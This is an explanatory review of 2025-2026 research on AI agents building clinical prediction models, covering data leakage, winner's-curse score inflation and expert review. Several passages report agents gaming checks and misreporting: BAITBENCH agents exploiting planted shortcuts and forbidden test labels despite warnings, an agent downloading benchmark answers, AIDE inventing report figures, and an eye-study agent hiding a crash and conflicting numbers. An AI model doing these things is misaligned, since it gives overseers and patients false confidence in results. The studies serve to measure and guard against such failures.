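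An agent could make this mistake even more easily. AIDE, for example, works from a short preview of the data, so a warning in a separate manual wouldn't reach it. There is no simple filter either. Many hospitals mark which diagnoses were present on admission, but in the US coders add that mark after discharge too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by when the record system stored each entry, and asking clinicians what was actually known by then.

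### How often agents' own code leaks

Several researchers say that generated code tends to leak, but few have measured how often. According to Roth's paper on workflows, a language model asked for a classifier "will evaluate on the test set" because most of the examples it learned from do so. The notebooks that Yang and colleagues searched make this plausible, but Roth gives no measurement. *SemPipes* reports from experience that pipelines generated by AIDE and another system, CatDB, often join the training and test data before scaling them or filling in missing values. It gives no rate either, and leaks of this kind added almost nothing in the two comparisons above. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents another agent, mentions a risk of leakage in generated scripts without saying how often it occurs.

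Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for data leakage. They gave the systems a new classification task with the data already split, after secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model built without using the test data should then get no more than about 80% or 70% of the test answers right, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used that data.

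The researchers found no sign of data leakage in either system. A few scores exceeded the limit, but the code showed that this was because the systems had used only part of the data or made up new data. Some of the finished papers didn't mention this. For a hospital, that would be as bad as a leak, because the reported score wouldn't reflect how well the model works on its patients.

However, the test could only have caught large leaks. In nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, accuracy was below 60%, so a leak that raised it by a few points would still have left it well under the limit. The systems also ran on language models from 2025 or earlier. The data was already split when they received it, so they could not make the mistake of preparing it before splitting it.

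*LeakBench* is the most direct measurement of leakage, and it includes recent language models. Bao and colleagues generated artificial hospital admissions with some columns that would be unknown on arrival, such as length of stay and the procedures and complications during it. They asked agents to choose features for a model that predicts death in hospital, and to maximize its AUC. Half of the requests told the agent to predict at admission and use no later information, while the rest didn't say when the prediction would be made. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking feature.

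| Language model and date of test | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 chose no leaking feature for either request in blinded chats, with one run per request. The August results are less reliable because the full logs no longer exist. Ten runs is also a small sample, and zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

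A simple program with no language model did the same as the agents. At each step it added the feature that raised the validation AUC most, and it picked up every leaking column in all ten runs. The request rewarded a high AUC and the leaking columns raised it, so the agents' behaviour can be explained without assuming bad intent. *LeakBench* tests for columns that become available too late to use in a prediction, while *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants other kinds of shortcut in the data that agents model.

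The first request was arguably unfair because it did not say when the prediction would be made, and without that time no column can be ruled out as recorded too late. But a hospital manager who types two sentences will probably write a similar request, and a good data scientist would ask when the prediction was for. With the September models, adding one instruction stopped the leaks in every run, so it is about the easiest precaution an agent's user can take.

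The instruction works only if the agent can tell which columns are filled in late. In an extra test without the instruction, Bao and colleagues varied the column names given to an agent running on Qwen2.5 14B, a much weaker model. It leaked in three of five runs when the names were clear, and in all five usable runs when the names were meaningless or misleading. There were few runs, but clear names may help an agent avoid late columns, and real hospital tables have many unclear headings, such as "PROC_CD3". Someone who knows when staff fill in each column would have to tell the agent.

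Independent clinicians haven't yet checked the benchmark's rules about when each column becomes available. Bao and colleagues also used real Chinese hospital records, in which they treated diagnoses marked as present on admission as known on arrival. Ramadan and colleagues warn against doing this with US records. The benchmark checks the features an agent declares, but not whether its code leaks information while preparing the data. Nobody seems to have published how often code written by current agents leaks data through duplicates, target encoding or patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

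## When the agent picks the model with the best score

A pipeline with no data leak can still produce an AUC that is too high, because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. The size of the error depends on how many models the agent tries and how many patients it scores them on.

### Twenty equally good models

Suppose an agent builds 20 readmission models that all have a true AUC of 0.77. The agent can only estimate each model's AUC from a limited number of patients, so each score is slightly off. If the errors are independent and their typical size, the standard error, is 0.02, most of the scores will fall between 0.73 and 0.81.

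The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 0.02, the best score is therefore expected to be 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.037 too high, close to the 0.040 that Roth measured for picking the best of ten versions on the test data. The agent will report an AUC of about 0.81 for a model whose true AUC is 0.77, even though the code contains no error for a reviewer to find.

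The table shows the expected excess for different numbers of models and validation patients, assuming that 15% of patients come back and the mistakes are independent.

| Models tried | 200 patients | 1,400 patients | 5,600 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.027 |

Scoring the models on four times as many patients halves the excess in the best score. The number of models tried matters less than people tend to expect. Going from 20 models to 200 increases the excess by about half, while going from 1,400 patients to 200 makes it more than two and a half times as large.

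An agent often scores all its models on the same patients, which reduces the inflation in the winner's score. If those patients happen to be easy to predict, all 20 scores rise together. This shared luck doesn't affect which model wins and is as likely to be bad as good, so only the luck specific to each model inflates the winner's score on average. If the models' mistakes have a correlation of r, the expected excess shrinks to 1.87 × 0.02 × √(1 − r), which is 0.019 for r = 0.75 and 0.008 for r = 0.95. An agent like AIDE makes one small change at a time, which produces many near-identical models, so r is probably high.

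In this example all the models are equally good, so the only harm is a misleading score. When the models differ in quality, the agent may also pass over a better model for one that scored higher by chance. Checking the chosen model once on the test data corrects the score but doesn't recover the better model. The check also stops working if people repeat it. For example, a manager who sends the agent back to work until the test AUC passes 0.80 is using the test data as validation data.

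### What agents lose by trusting their own scores

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance agents lose by choosing the wrong model. The agents worked on 22 MLE-bench competitions, mainly with DeepSeek R1 as the language model and partly with OpenAI's o3. They scored each candidate model by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into five parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it on the other four. Each agent ran for at most 24 hours and then submitted the candidate with the best score.

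If the agents had instead submitted the candidate with the best result on the hidden test data, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. That is a large gap, given that the best agent's medal rate was 47.7%. Some of it comes from luck, because choosing the best test result also favors candidates that happened to do well on that test. The same comparison would show a gap even among 20 equally good models.

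In *AIRA2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that the real problem was how the agents scored their models. Each candidate program made its own split of the data and reported its own result, so a mediocre model with an easy split could outscore a good model with a hard one. Sometimes a bug in the scoring code produced a perfect score whatever the data, and the search then had no higher score to find.

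Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the agents. They gave the agents 80% of the labelled records for training, used 10% to guide the search and kept 10% only for choosing the final model. The agents never had the answers for the last two groups, and a separate program calculated the scores. The researchers tested this on 30 competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Agents that scored themselves did better than 56.8% of human entrants on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so the extra two days did not help. With the fixed, hidden scoring, the averages were 71.8% and 76.0%. The researchers put the benefit at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, a little less than the 15.0 and 19.7 points between these averages.

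They also tested whether the agents had overfitted, that is, adapted their models to quirks of the records that guided the search. If so, choosing the winner on the untouched 10% should have worked clearly better, but it made hardly any difference. They conclude that the decline in earlier work came from noisy, inconsistent scoring, though they don't rule out real overfitting once agents have more computing power. The chosen model still scored about 4 points below the best candidate on the test data. The new procedure introduced the fixed split, the hidden answers and the outside scoring together, so it's unclear from this experiment which helped most.

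In their experiments with GLM 5.2, Brilliantov and colleagues compared the submission an agent chose with the best one it had made. When the agent made independent attempts, its choice ranked 6.8 percentile points below its best submission (95% interval 4.3 to 9.6). In one long session, the gap was only 1.9 points (0.8 to 3.2). A likely reason, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that a long session keeps using one validation split, while each independent attempt makes its own, so scores from different attempts aren't comparable.

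They then tried three ways to close the gap between independent attempts, with 12 hours per competition. Percentiles are relative to the human entrants.

| Change | Chosen submission | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation answers | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting pipeline and split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

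Hiding the validation answers barely narrowed the gap and left the agents with fewer records to train on. The shared start narrowed the gap most, but it did this by making the best submission worse, and the chosen submission was no better than before. A small gap therefore means that the agent picked nearly the best of its submissions, which may all have been poor. The uncertainty ranges for the chosen submissions overlap, and Brilliantov and colleagues warn against strong conclusions.

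Hidden scoring helped a lot in one study and little in the other, possibly because the agents searched differently. *AIRA2* ran eight agents in parallel for up to three days and built new candidates from the highest scorers, so one false high score could skew everything that followed. Independent attempts don't build on each other, so a false score can affect only the final choice. Neither study tested this explanation.

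### Why agents may overfit less than theory allows

Medals and percentiles show whether the agent chose well, but not how far its reported score was from the model's true performance. In theory the gap could be very large, because an agent that gets an exact score after every attempt can gradually work out the answers in the validation data and fit its model to them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, argue that picking the model with the best score rarely leads to overfitting. They point to an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which found little overfitting even though entrants had repeatedly checked their scores against the same data. They suggest this is because a good modelling strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as "random forest, 500 trees, logarithm of creatinine". A strategy that fits in one line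 can't depend much on the peculiarities of 5,000 particular patients, because one line is too short to describe them.

They tested the idea with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, ranging from census records to images and text:

1. One agent searched for a good model, for up to several hundred attempts. It got a validation score each time but never had the validation records.
2. Another agent condensed the strategy behind each improvement into a note of at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words.
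3. A fresh agent built a model from the note and the training data alone.

In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the first agent's validation score or beat it. Fresh agents given an empty note scored only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the useful information was in the notes. The first agents' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on separate data that no agent had used.

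#### Counting the ways to be misled

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues withheld even the score and told the agents only whether each new model was better than the best so far. The agents did as well as before, and the restriction makes it possible to calculate how misleading the validation data can be.

Suppose the agent may make 50 attempts and stops after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. From the validation data, the agent can learn only which six of the other 49 attempts were improvements, so there are about 14 million possible histories. Each history leads to one particular model. The training data and the agent's habits determine these models in advance, and the validation data only affects which of them the agent ends up with.

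For one fixed model, the chance that its accuracy on n random records differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For N models, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure, δ, gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

N appears inside a logarithm, so even 14 million possible models widen the margin of error only modestly. The number of records affects it far more. The table gives the margin in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% confidence for all seven improvements together (so δ is 0.05/7 for each).

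| Validation records | First model | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

In the experiments the actual differences were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

### A clinic with a few hundred patients

Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 validation records per dataset. If a clinic sets aside only 200 patients, the guarantee is that measured accuracy overstates true accuracy by no more than 23.5 points, so a model that scores 80% on those patients could have a true accuracy of 57%. The typical error would be much smaller than this upper limit, but a guarantee that loose is not reassuring. Half of the 23.5 points applies even to the first model, before the agent has made any choice, because 200 patients are too few to measure accuracy well. The formula covers accuracy but not AUC, whose margin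 of error depends heavily on how many patients had the outcome.

Even when the choice of model can be described briefly, luck can inflate its score at a small clinic. Picking one of 20 models takes fewer than five yes-or-no answers, yet with 200 patients the winner's AUC may still be nearly 0.10 too high. The short description explains why hundreds of attempts do little more damage than a few, but it doesn't make up for a lack of patients.

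The researchers used small validation sets in some of their stress tests, including one with 200 images. But in those tests they also gave the agents the validation records and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, so the results don't show the effect of small size alone. The agents trained on the validation records. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents working from 128-token notes couldn't reproduce any of those 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. As a rough check, a hospital could ask a new agent to rebuild the model from a short description without the validation data.

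The best evidence on small datasets comes from ordinary automatic tuning, in which a program tries many settings for one kind of model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) analysed 14,400 tuning runs on samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 records. Each run tried 500 random settings and kept the best. With 500 records and a single split, which leaves 100 for validation, the winner's validation AUC exceeded its test AUC by a fitted average of about 0.05 for a simple linear model and about 0.07 for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

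Using 5,000 records instead of 500 reduced the difference by about 0.026. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, with new splits each time, reduced it by about 0.028, so a clinic that can't get more patients can get a similar benefit by repeating cross-validation. These averages rest on the simplifying assumption that each factor adds a fixed amount, regardless of the others.

Schneider and colleagues also studied several larger collections of tuning runs to find out how often tuning makes a model worse. They left out runs in which there was almost nothing to gain. Of the remaining runs, about 60% ended with a model that did at least as well on new data as any earlier leader in the search. About 10% ended with one that did worse on new data than the first setting tried.

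An agent might do better than this, since it tries sensible ideas rather than random settings. It might do worse, because it can also change the features and the data cleaning. Nobody seems to have measured which happens when an agent has data from a few hundred real patients and can't open the validation data.

### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

Bertran and colleagues' reassuring results depend on the agents receiving only scores from the validation data. A hospital that uploads its whole table also gives the agent the validation and test records. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) tests what agents do with roughly that access.

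The researchers invented three prediction tasks with 50 numerical features and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 records. The agent got 80% of the records for training and 20% as a public test set. It could run a scoring program on the public test set as often as it liked. The file also contained the answers, which the instructions told it not to use directly. Each task offered a shortcut that would raise the public score but fail on a further set of records, which the agent never had. In two tasks, the agent could ignore the shortcut and build a reasonable model from the features:

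- In the entity-overlap task, each person, device or other "entity" had four records in the training data and one in the public test set. An agent could look up an entity's earlier outcomes instead of predicting the new one.
- In the near-duplicate task, each public test record had four almost identical copies in the training data, with exactly the same outcome to copy.
- In the no-signal task, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to predict.

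Seven agents did each task 60 times, with a warning in half of the runs. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each final solution exploited a shortcut. On average, they judged that 57.1% of runs did. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal. It was highest with the least data, 70.7% for 100 records compared with 47.9% for 100,000, although entity overlap didn't follow this pattern.

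The no-signal task isolates the effect of selection. With 100 records, the public test set has 20. If an agent made 20 independent sets of guesses at those labels and kept the best, its expected accuracy on them would be about 71%, although its true accuracy would be 50%. With 100,000 records, the same approach would give less than 51%. The rate of 16.3% is low partly because of how it was defined. Agents frequently used the forbidden labels to compare models, but the judges accepted this if the final model did no better than chance on the hidden records.

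#### The same patients on both sides

The entity-overlap task simulates the leak from repeat patients, and its formula shows how large that leak can be. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, and each patient has five stays on record, four in the training data and one in the test data. Under the formula, 40% of the variation in length of stay would come from recorded facts, such as age and diagnosis, 40% from lasting differences between patients that no column records, such as whether someone at home can look after them, and 20% from chance.

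A model that uses only the recorded facts can explain at most 40% of the variation, while one that averages a patient's other four stays can explain about 75% on this test. The averaging model explains none of the variation for patients who have never been to the hospital before, because they have no other stays to average. To measure how well a model does on new patients, the hospital has to put all of a patient's stays in either the training set or the test set.

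However, looking up earlier stays isn't always cheating. If a patient has been in hospital four times, her doctors would want the fifth prediction to take those stays into account, as long as they really came first. Using them is a mistake only if the model is meant for new patients, as in *BAITBENCH*, where the hidden records all came from new entities. The agents weren't told this in the standard instructions, which were to get the best score on the public test set and keep going until someone stopped them. Some of the 57.1% is therefore better described as following instructions.

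#### The warning

The runs with a warning are harder to excuse because the instructions prohibited relying on any strategy that would make the public score misleading, and named leakage, duplication and entity overlap. An agent that suspected one of these was supposed to drop the solution and report the problem.

| Language model | Exploited a shortcut, no warning | Exploited a shortcut, warning |
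|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. Kimi's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In a smaller follow-up, agents had to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. They still exploited a shortcut in 56.3% of runs with at least one recorded experiment, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

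This contrasts with *LeakBench*, where one sentence about the time of prediction stopped newer models from choosing leaking columns. That sentence gave the agents a fact they could check each column against. With the *BAITBENCH* warning, agents had to work out whether a gain was real, and they were still asked for the best public score. The models also differ, and all seven in *BAITBENCH* are older than the best models of December 2026, so the better result in *LeakBench* may simply reflect better models.

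Using AI judges is less of a weakness than it might seem. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model, GLM-5.2, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. Human reviewers agreed with each judge in only 19 of 25 cases, but the researchers had deliberately picked difficult ones. In the two tasks with a real signal, every solution the judges marked as exploiting a shortcut did worse on the hidden records than on the other set, usually by a wide margin, whereas the remaining solutions typically did almost equally well on both. The judges could see the hidden results, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the drop can be measured without relying on their opinions.

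The artificial data are a bigger limitation. The researchers planted a strong shortcut in every task, so the rates don't show how often agents would find and use one in real hospital records. But agents do take shortcuts with real data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried their system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with 5 of the 11. On a set of finance questions, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the answers from the internet and looking them up.

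The agents in *BAITBENCH* often described their shortcuts openly. In 43% of the 681 runs that both judges marked as exploiting a shortcut, the agent named it and presented it as a successful method. In another 17%, the agent questioned whether the shortcut was valid. On reading that averaging each patient's other stays had given the biggest improvement, a data scientist would immediately ask how the agent had split the data, but a hospital manager might well take it as good news.

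## What non-experts can obtain and what expert reviewers catch

A hospital manager who can't judge an agent's pipeline may still get a good one. Several experiments from 2026 tested what agents and language models produce when asked for a predictive model. In other experiments, specialists reviewed the code or the finished model and found faults that a lay user would probably have missed.

### Imaging models from plain requests

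*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for doctors building their own models. At University Hospital Aachen in Germany, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 five imaging tasks in everyday language. One request was for a model to tell melanoma from a nevus (an ordinary mole), and ended "Please try your best to not miss a single case."

Claude turned each request into a structured description of the task and wrote a minimal working program. It then had up to 30 rounds to improve the program. In each round it changed the code, trained the model for up to 40 minutes and kept the change only if the validation result improved. Claude never had access to the test images. The researchers used those once per task, after the last round, to compare the first model with the final one, so the test results aren't inflated by picking the best of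 many scores.

On the melanoma request, the AUC rose from 0.775 to 0.942. If a clinic accepts that the model will flag 20 of every 100 harmless moles, the first version would catch 60 of every 100 melanomas and the final version would catch 91.

In another task, Claude had to find and mark wrist fractures on children's X-rays. Only 425 of about 8,000 training images had a box drawn around the fracture, and the rest were labelled only as fractured or not. Claude noticed this, though the request didn't mention it, and trained a first model on the 425 images. It then used that model to draw boxes on thousands of others and trained again on both sets. The share of fractures found rose from 51% to 72%, while the share of marks that were correct fell from 96% to 94%. A doctor with no training in machine learning would probably not have suggested this method.

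The gains are less impressive than they look, because they were measured from the agent's own first attempt, which only had to run. The study didn't compare the agent's models with any built by a specialist. Another request was for a model that sorted skin lesions into eight kinds, with priority to melanoma, and the final model still missed about a quarter of the melanomas. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, which made the test easier than the one in the melanoma experiment by Richter and colleagues. The researchers phrased the requests to sound like a clinician's, and they say their results don't prove that clinicians can now develop models independently.

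#### The chest drains

The fifth task was to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model can therefore score well by detecting the tube, but this is useless for diagnosis because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed.

In the training data, about 60% of the images with pneumothorax seemed to show a drain, compared with 10% of the others. A rule based only on whether a drain was present had an AUC of 0.746. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score would probably keep this shortcut.

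The request warned Claude about the drains, so Claude trained the model on balanced numbers of images with and without pneumothorax and with and without drains. It also penalised the model for learning features that revealed whether a drain was present. A false alarm was a patient without pneumothorax whom the model flagged anyway. The share of false alarms in patients with a drain was 60% for a model trained without these measures and 31% for the model trained with them.

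Only about 10% of the patients without pneumothorax had a drain, so if drains made no difference, patients with drains would account for about 10% of the false alarms. When their share was 60%, a patient with a drain was about 13 times as likely to get a false alarm as a patient without one. When the share fell to 31%, the patient with a drain was still about four times as likely. Part of that fall could come from more false alarms among patients without drains, but the correlation between the model's predictions and the presence of a drain, after allowing for who really had pneumothorax, also fell, from 0.48 to 0.26.

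This success depended heavily on people who knew about the problem. The request named it. Because the X-ray collection didn't record which images showed a drain, the researchers had to find another collection that did, use their system to build a drain detector, and use the detector's output as labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether the agent can find shortcuts that nobody has mentioned.

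Chest drains are a well-known example, so a current AI model might raise the issue unprompted. It is much less likely to have information on local practice, such as one hospital using its portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A radiologist who works there would know this, but might not realise that a predictive model could learn to recognise the machine.

### Failures that anyone can see

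Little harm results when a non-expert fails to build a predictive model, and this was a common outcome in a benchmark on reproductive health. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models four prediction tasks from past scientific competitions. Each language model had one attempt to write a complete program in R and one in Python, without running it or correcting errors, so none was working as an agent.

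Four of the eight models never produced a program that completed a task. The other four were OpenAI's o3-mini-high and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all much older than the best models of December 2026. Their R programs worked in 14 of 16 cases and their Python programs in 7 of 16. The other programs stopped with an error, for example because they tried to load software packages that didn't exist or failed to match the measurements to the right patients' details. An agent would have seen the error message and been able to try again.

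The table compares the best result from any language model with the results of the human teams in the competitions. The first two rows give the typical error in weeks, so lower is better, and the other two give the AUC.

| Task | Best language model | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from gene activity in blood | 5.42 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Age of the placenta, from chemical marks on DNA | 1.12 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1.24 weeks |
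| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

On the placenta task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 beat the best human team with about a page of code. That team had used a more complicated method and extra clinical information. On the other tasks, the human teams had advantages, such as more data about each patient or feedback from the test set between attempts.

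On preterm birth, the median team's model had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. A biologist who can't code might be delighted to match that result. The program would run and draw its chart as usual, so the biologist would need to understand what an AUC of 0.57 means to recognize that the model was nearly useless.

Sarwal and colleagues found no leaks between training and test data in the working programs. However, the competitions had already split the data, and the prompts specified its source and size, the outcome to predict and the measure of success. Writing such a prompt is already a good part of an expert's work.

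### Three silent errors in an eye study

The opposite failure is a program that runs and produces believable numbers but is wrong. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work on data that one of them had already analysed and published. The data cover 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular macular degeneration, a retinal disease that doctors treat with repeated injections into the eye.

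The researchers ran the agent 27 times, using three versions of Claude's software: an ordinary chat, a coding tool called Code and a more autonomous one called Cowork. In nine runs, the agent only had to suggest research questions. In another nine, it got the aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it got a detailed plan based on the original study. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, 17 finished and one failed completely.

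#### A missing equals sign

One question was how long treated eyes took to reach good vision, defined as reading at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The original analysis included 5,978 eyes, but all six Chat and Code runs where the agent wrote its own plan included only 5,794. The study's table of results lists the same number for a seventh run, in Cowork.

The code used a strict inequality where the original included the boundary. In most programming languages, "less than 70" and "70 or less" differ by one character, and they give different results only for values of exactly 70. Here the stricter version dropped 184 eyes, about 3% of the total.

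The main result, the median time to reach good vision, was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not the run included the missing eyes. The error was therefore fairly harmless in this case, but for the same reason nobody could have found it by checking whether the median looked reasonable.

#### A variable the plan ruled out

The detailed plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the main statistical formula, and the reason for doing so. The number grows the longer an eye stays in treatment, so it partly reflects how the treatment is going. In all eight completed runs that had the detailed plan, the agent set up the data as described but put the injection count into the formula anyway.

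The effect appears in the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly different eyes reach good vision. In the original analysis, an eye that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at a rate about 43% higher (a hazard ratio of 1.434). The agent made the same mistake in all eight runs, but its figure was between 22% and 26% in four of them and stayed close to 43% in the other four.

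#### Too many rows

Concordance is the counterpart of AUC for models that predict the timing of events rather than yes-or-no outcomes. It is roughly the share of pairs of eyes that the model puts in the right order. The original model had a concordance of 0.749, and the figure reported in one Cowork run was 0.867.

That run had switched from R to Python without being told to. The analysis divides each eye's time in treatment into intervals, with one row of data per interval. The Python code divided the time too finely, producing 83,088 rows instead of the original 35,949. Wu and colleagues say that no one could have detected this from the model's output. The row count would have revealed the error, but only to someone who checked it and knew roughly how many rows to expect.

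#### Why the usual reassurances failed

A manager would not have found the errors by checking that the plan was competent, that several runs agreed or that the report made sense, though any of these might reasonably be reassuring.

The agent named the right statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, but the quality of a plan didn't predict the quality of the code. The most detailed plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it. Another good plan treated vision as a continuous measurement, but the code divided it into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the program and reported the corrected results without mentioning the crash. The vaguest plan led to code that selected exactly the right eyes. Eighteen runs are weak evidence about plans in general, but they are enough to show that approving a plan doesn't amount to checking the code.

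Repeating the analysis did not expose the error because the agent dropped the same 184 eyes in six separate sessions. Comparing those sessions would have increased confidence in the wrong number. Using another company's model might not provide an independent check either, since different language models wrote programs that made identical predictions on some of the reproductive health tasks.

The written results didn't warn readers that the analysis was faulty, because the text nearly always matched the program's output. In the melanoma experiment, by contrast, AIDE had invented figures for its reports. The run with too many rows also got one effect backwards, and its summary described better vision at the start as "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision. A manager might find this interesting where an eye doctor would find it hard to believe.

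In separate sessions without the data, Claude could correctly state the published number of eyes (5,978) and hazard ratio. During the analyses, it reported different numbers and didn't mention the conflict.

#### What the study covers

This was a statistical analysis of a group of past patients, and no one planned to use the results to score new ones, so it doesn't show how often an agent's predictive model would harm a patient. But similar mistakes could happen in a predictive pipeline. For example, a readmission model meant for patients aged 65 and over could leave out everyone who is exactly 65, or use a feature that its instructions ruled out.

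The study tested one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasn't the strongest model available even when the experiment began in February 2026. More detailed instructions helped. When the plan specified who belonged in the analysis, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

The researchers could find the errors because they had a published analysis to compare with, and its analyst confirmed what they found. A hospital with a new question has no such analysis to check against. Wu and colleagues warn that checking code line by line uses up much of the time the agent saves.

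The answer key was also flawed, because the original analysis didn't allow for two eyes belonging to the same patient and some of the data violated an assumption of its statistical method. The agents made the first mistake too and never tested the assumption. When the researchers later told them to run standard checks, they did so in 17 of 18 runs. As with the *LeakBench* instruction about the time of prediction, the agents could do the work once someone knew to ask for it.

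### Doctors and data scientists reviewing together

In the eye study, specialists examined the agent's work after it had finished. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco, present HACHI, a system that involves specialists during development. An agent builds a model, a group of specialists criticises it, and the agent builds another.

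The agent reads thousands of doctors' and nurses' notes and writes yes-or-no questions that might predict the outcome, such as "Does the note mention the patient having a headache?" It answers each question for every patient, fits a simple model that adds up points for the answers, and keeps the questions that raise the validation AUC most. The finished model has only five or ten questions, so a doctor can read all of it.

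The specialists meet after each round to review the questions, their weights and the patients the model got wrong. Data scientists turn the group's comments into new instructions or code. The groups spent one to two hours on each review and needed three or four rounds. The paper's main text doesn't name the language model.

#### Head injuries in children

The first task was to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury, so that the others could avoid the radiation from a CT scan. The group had one pediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with notes from 800 visits, half of which had ended in a diagnosis of brain injury.

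The first model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the group. One of its five questions was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors typically learn about a brain bleed from the scan, so the question was useless for deciding whether to order the scan.

The team had tried to prevent this by using only notes time-stamped before the scan, or the history and examination section of the doctor's note. But about half of the children concerned had come from another hospital, where they had already been scanned or diagnosed. Other notes mentioned scan results despite their earlier time stamps, because of how hospital staff wrote them. After the team removed all these patients, the same model's AUC fell to 0.88.

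The *LeakBench* instruction to use nothing recorded after the time of prediction might not have helped here, because the information was already available according to the time stamps. Someone had to become suspicious of a brain bleed in the notes and trace how it got there.

The group found three other problems:

- One question in the first model was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness. It didn't ask what the score was. The model had picked up a habit of note-writing, so the group told the agent to ask only about the patient.
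- In the second model, a normal score on the same scale raised the predicted risk of brain injury, the reverse of what a doctor would expect. The data scientists changed the search so that it would accept a question only if its effect went in the direction the language model expected from medical knowledge.
- The third model had an overall AUC of 0.90, but it was 0.93 at the hospital's Oakland site and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three quarters of the patients and tends to see more serious injuries. Loss of consciousness, the model's most important question, worked well there but not at Mission Bay.

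For the fourth model, the agent weighted the two sites equally. The AUC stayed at 0.93 in Oakland and rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay. The model also contained an odd question, whether the child had a head injury at all. The group found on checking that it made sense, because in about 5% of cases nobody knew for certain what had happened to the child.

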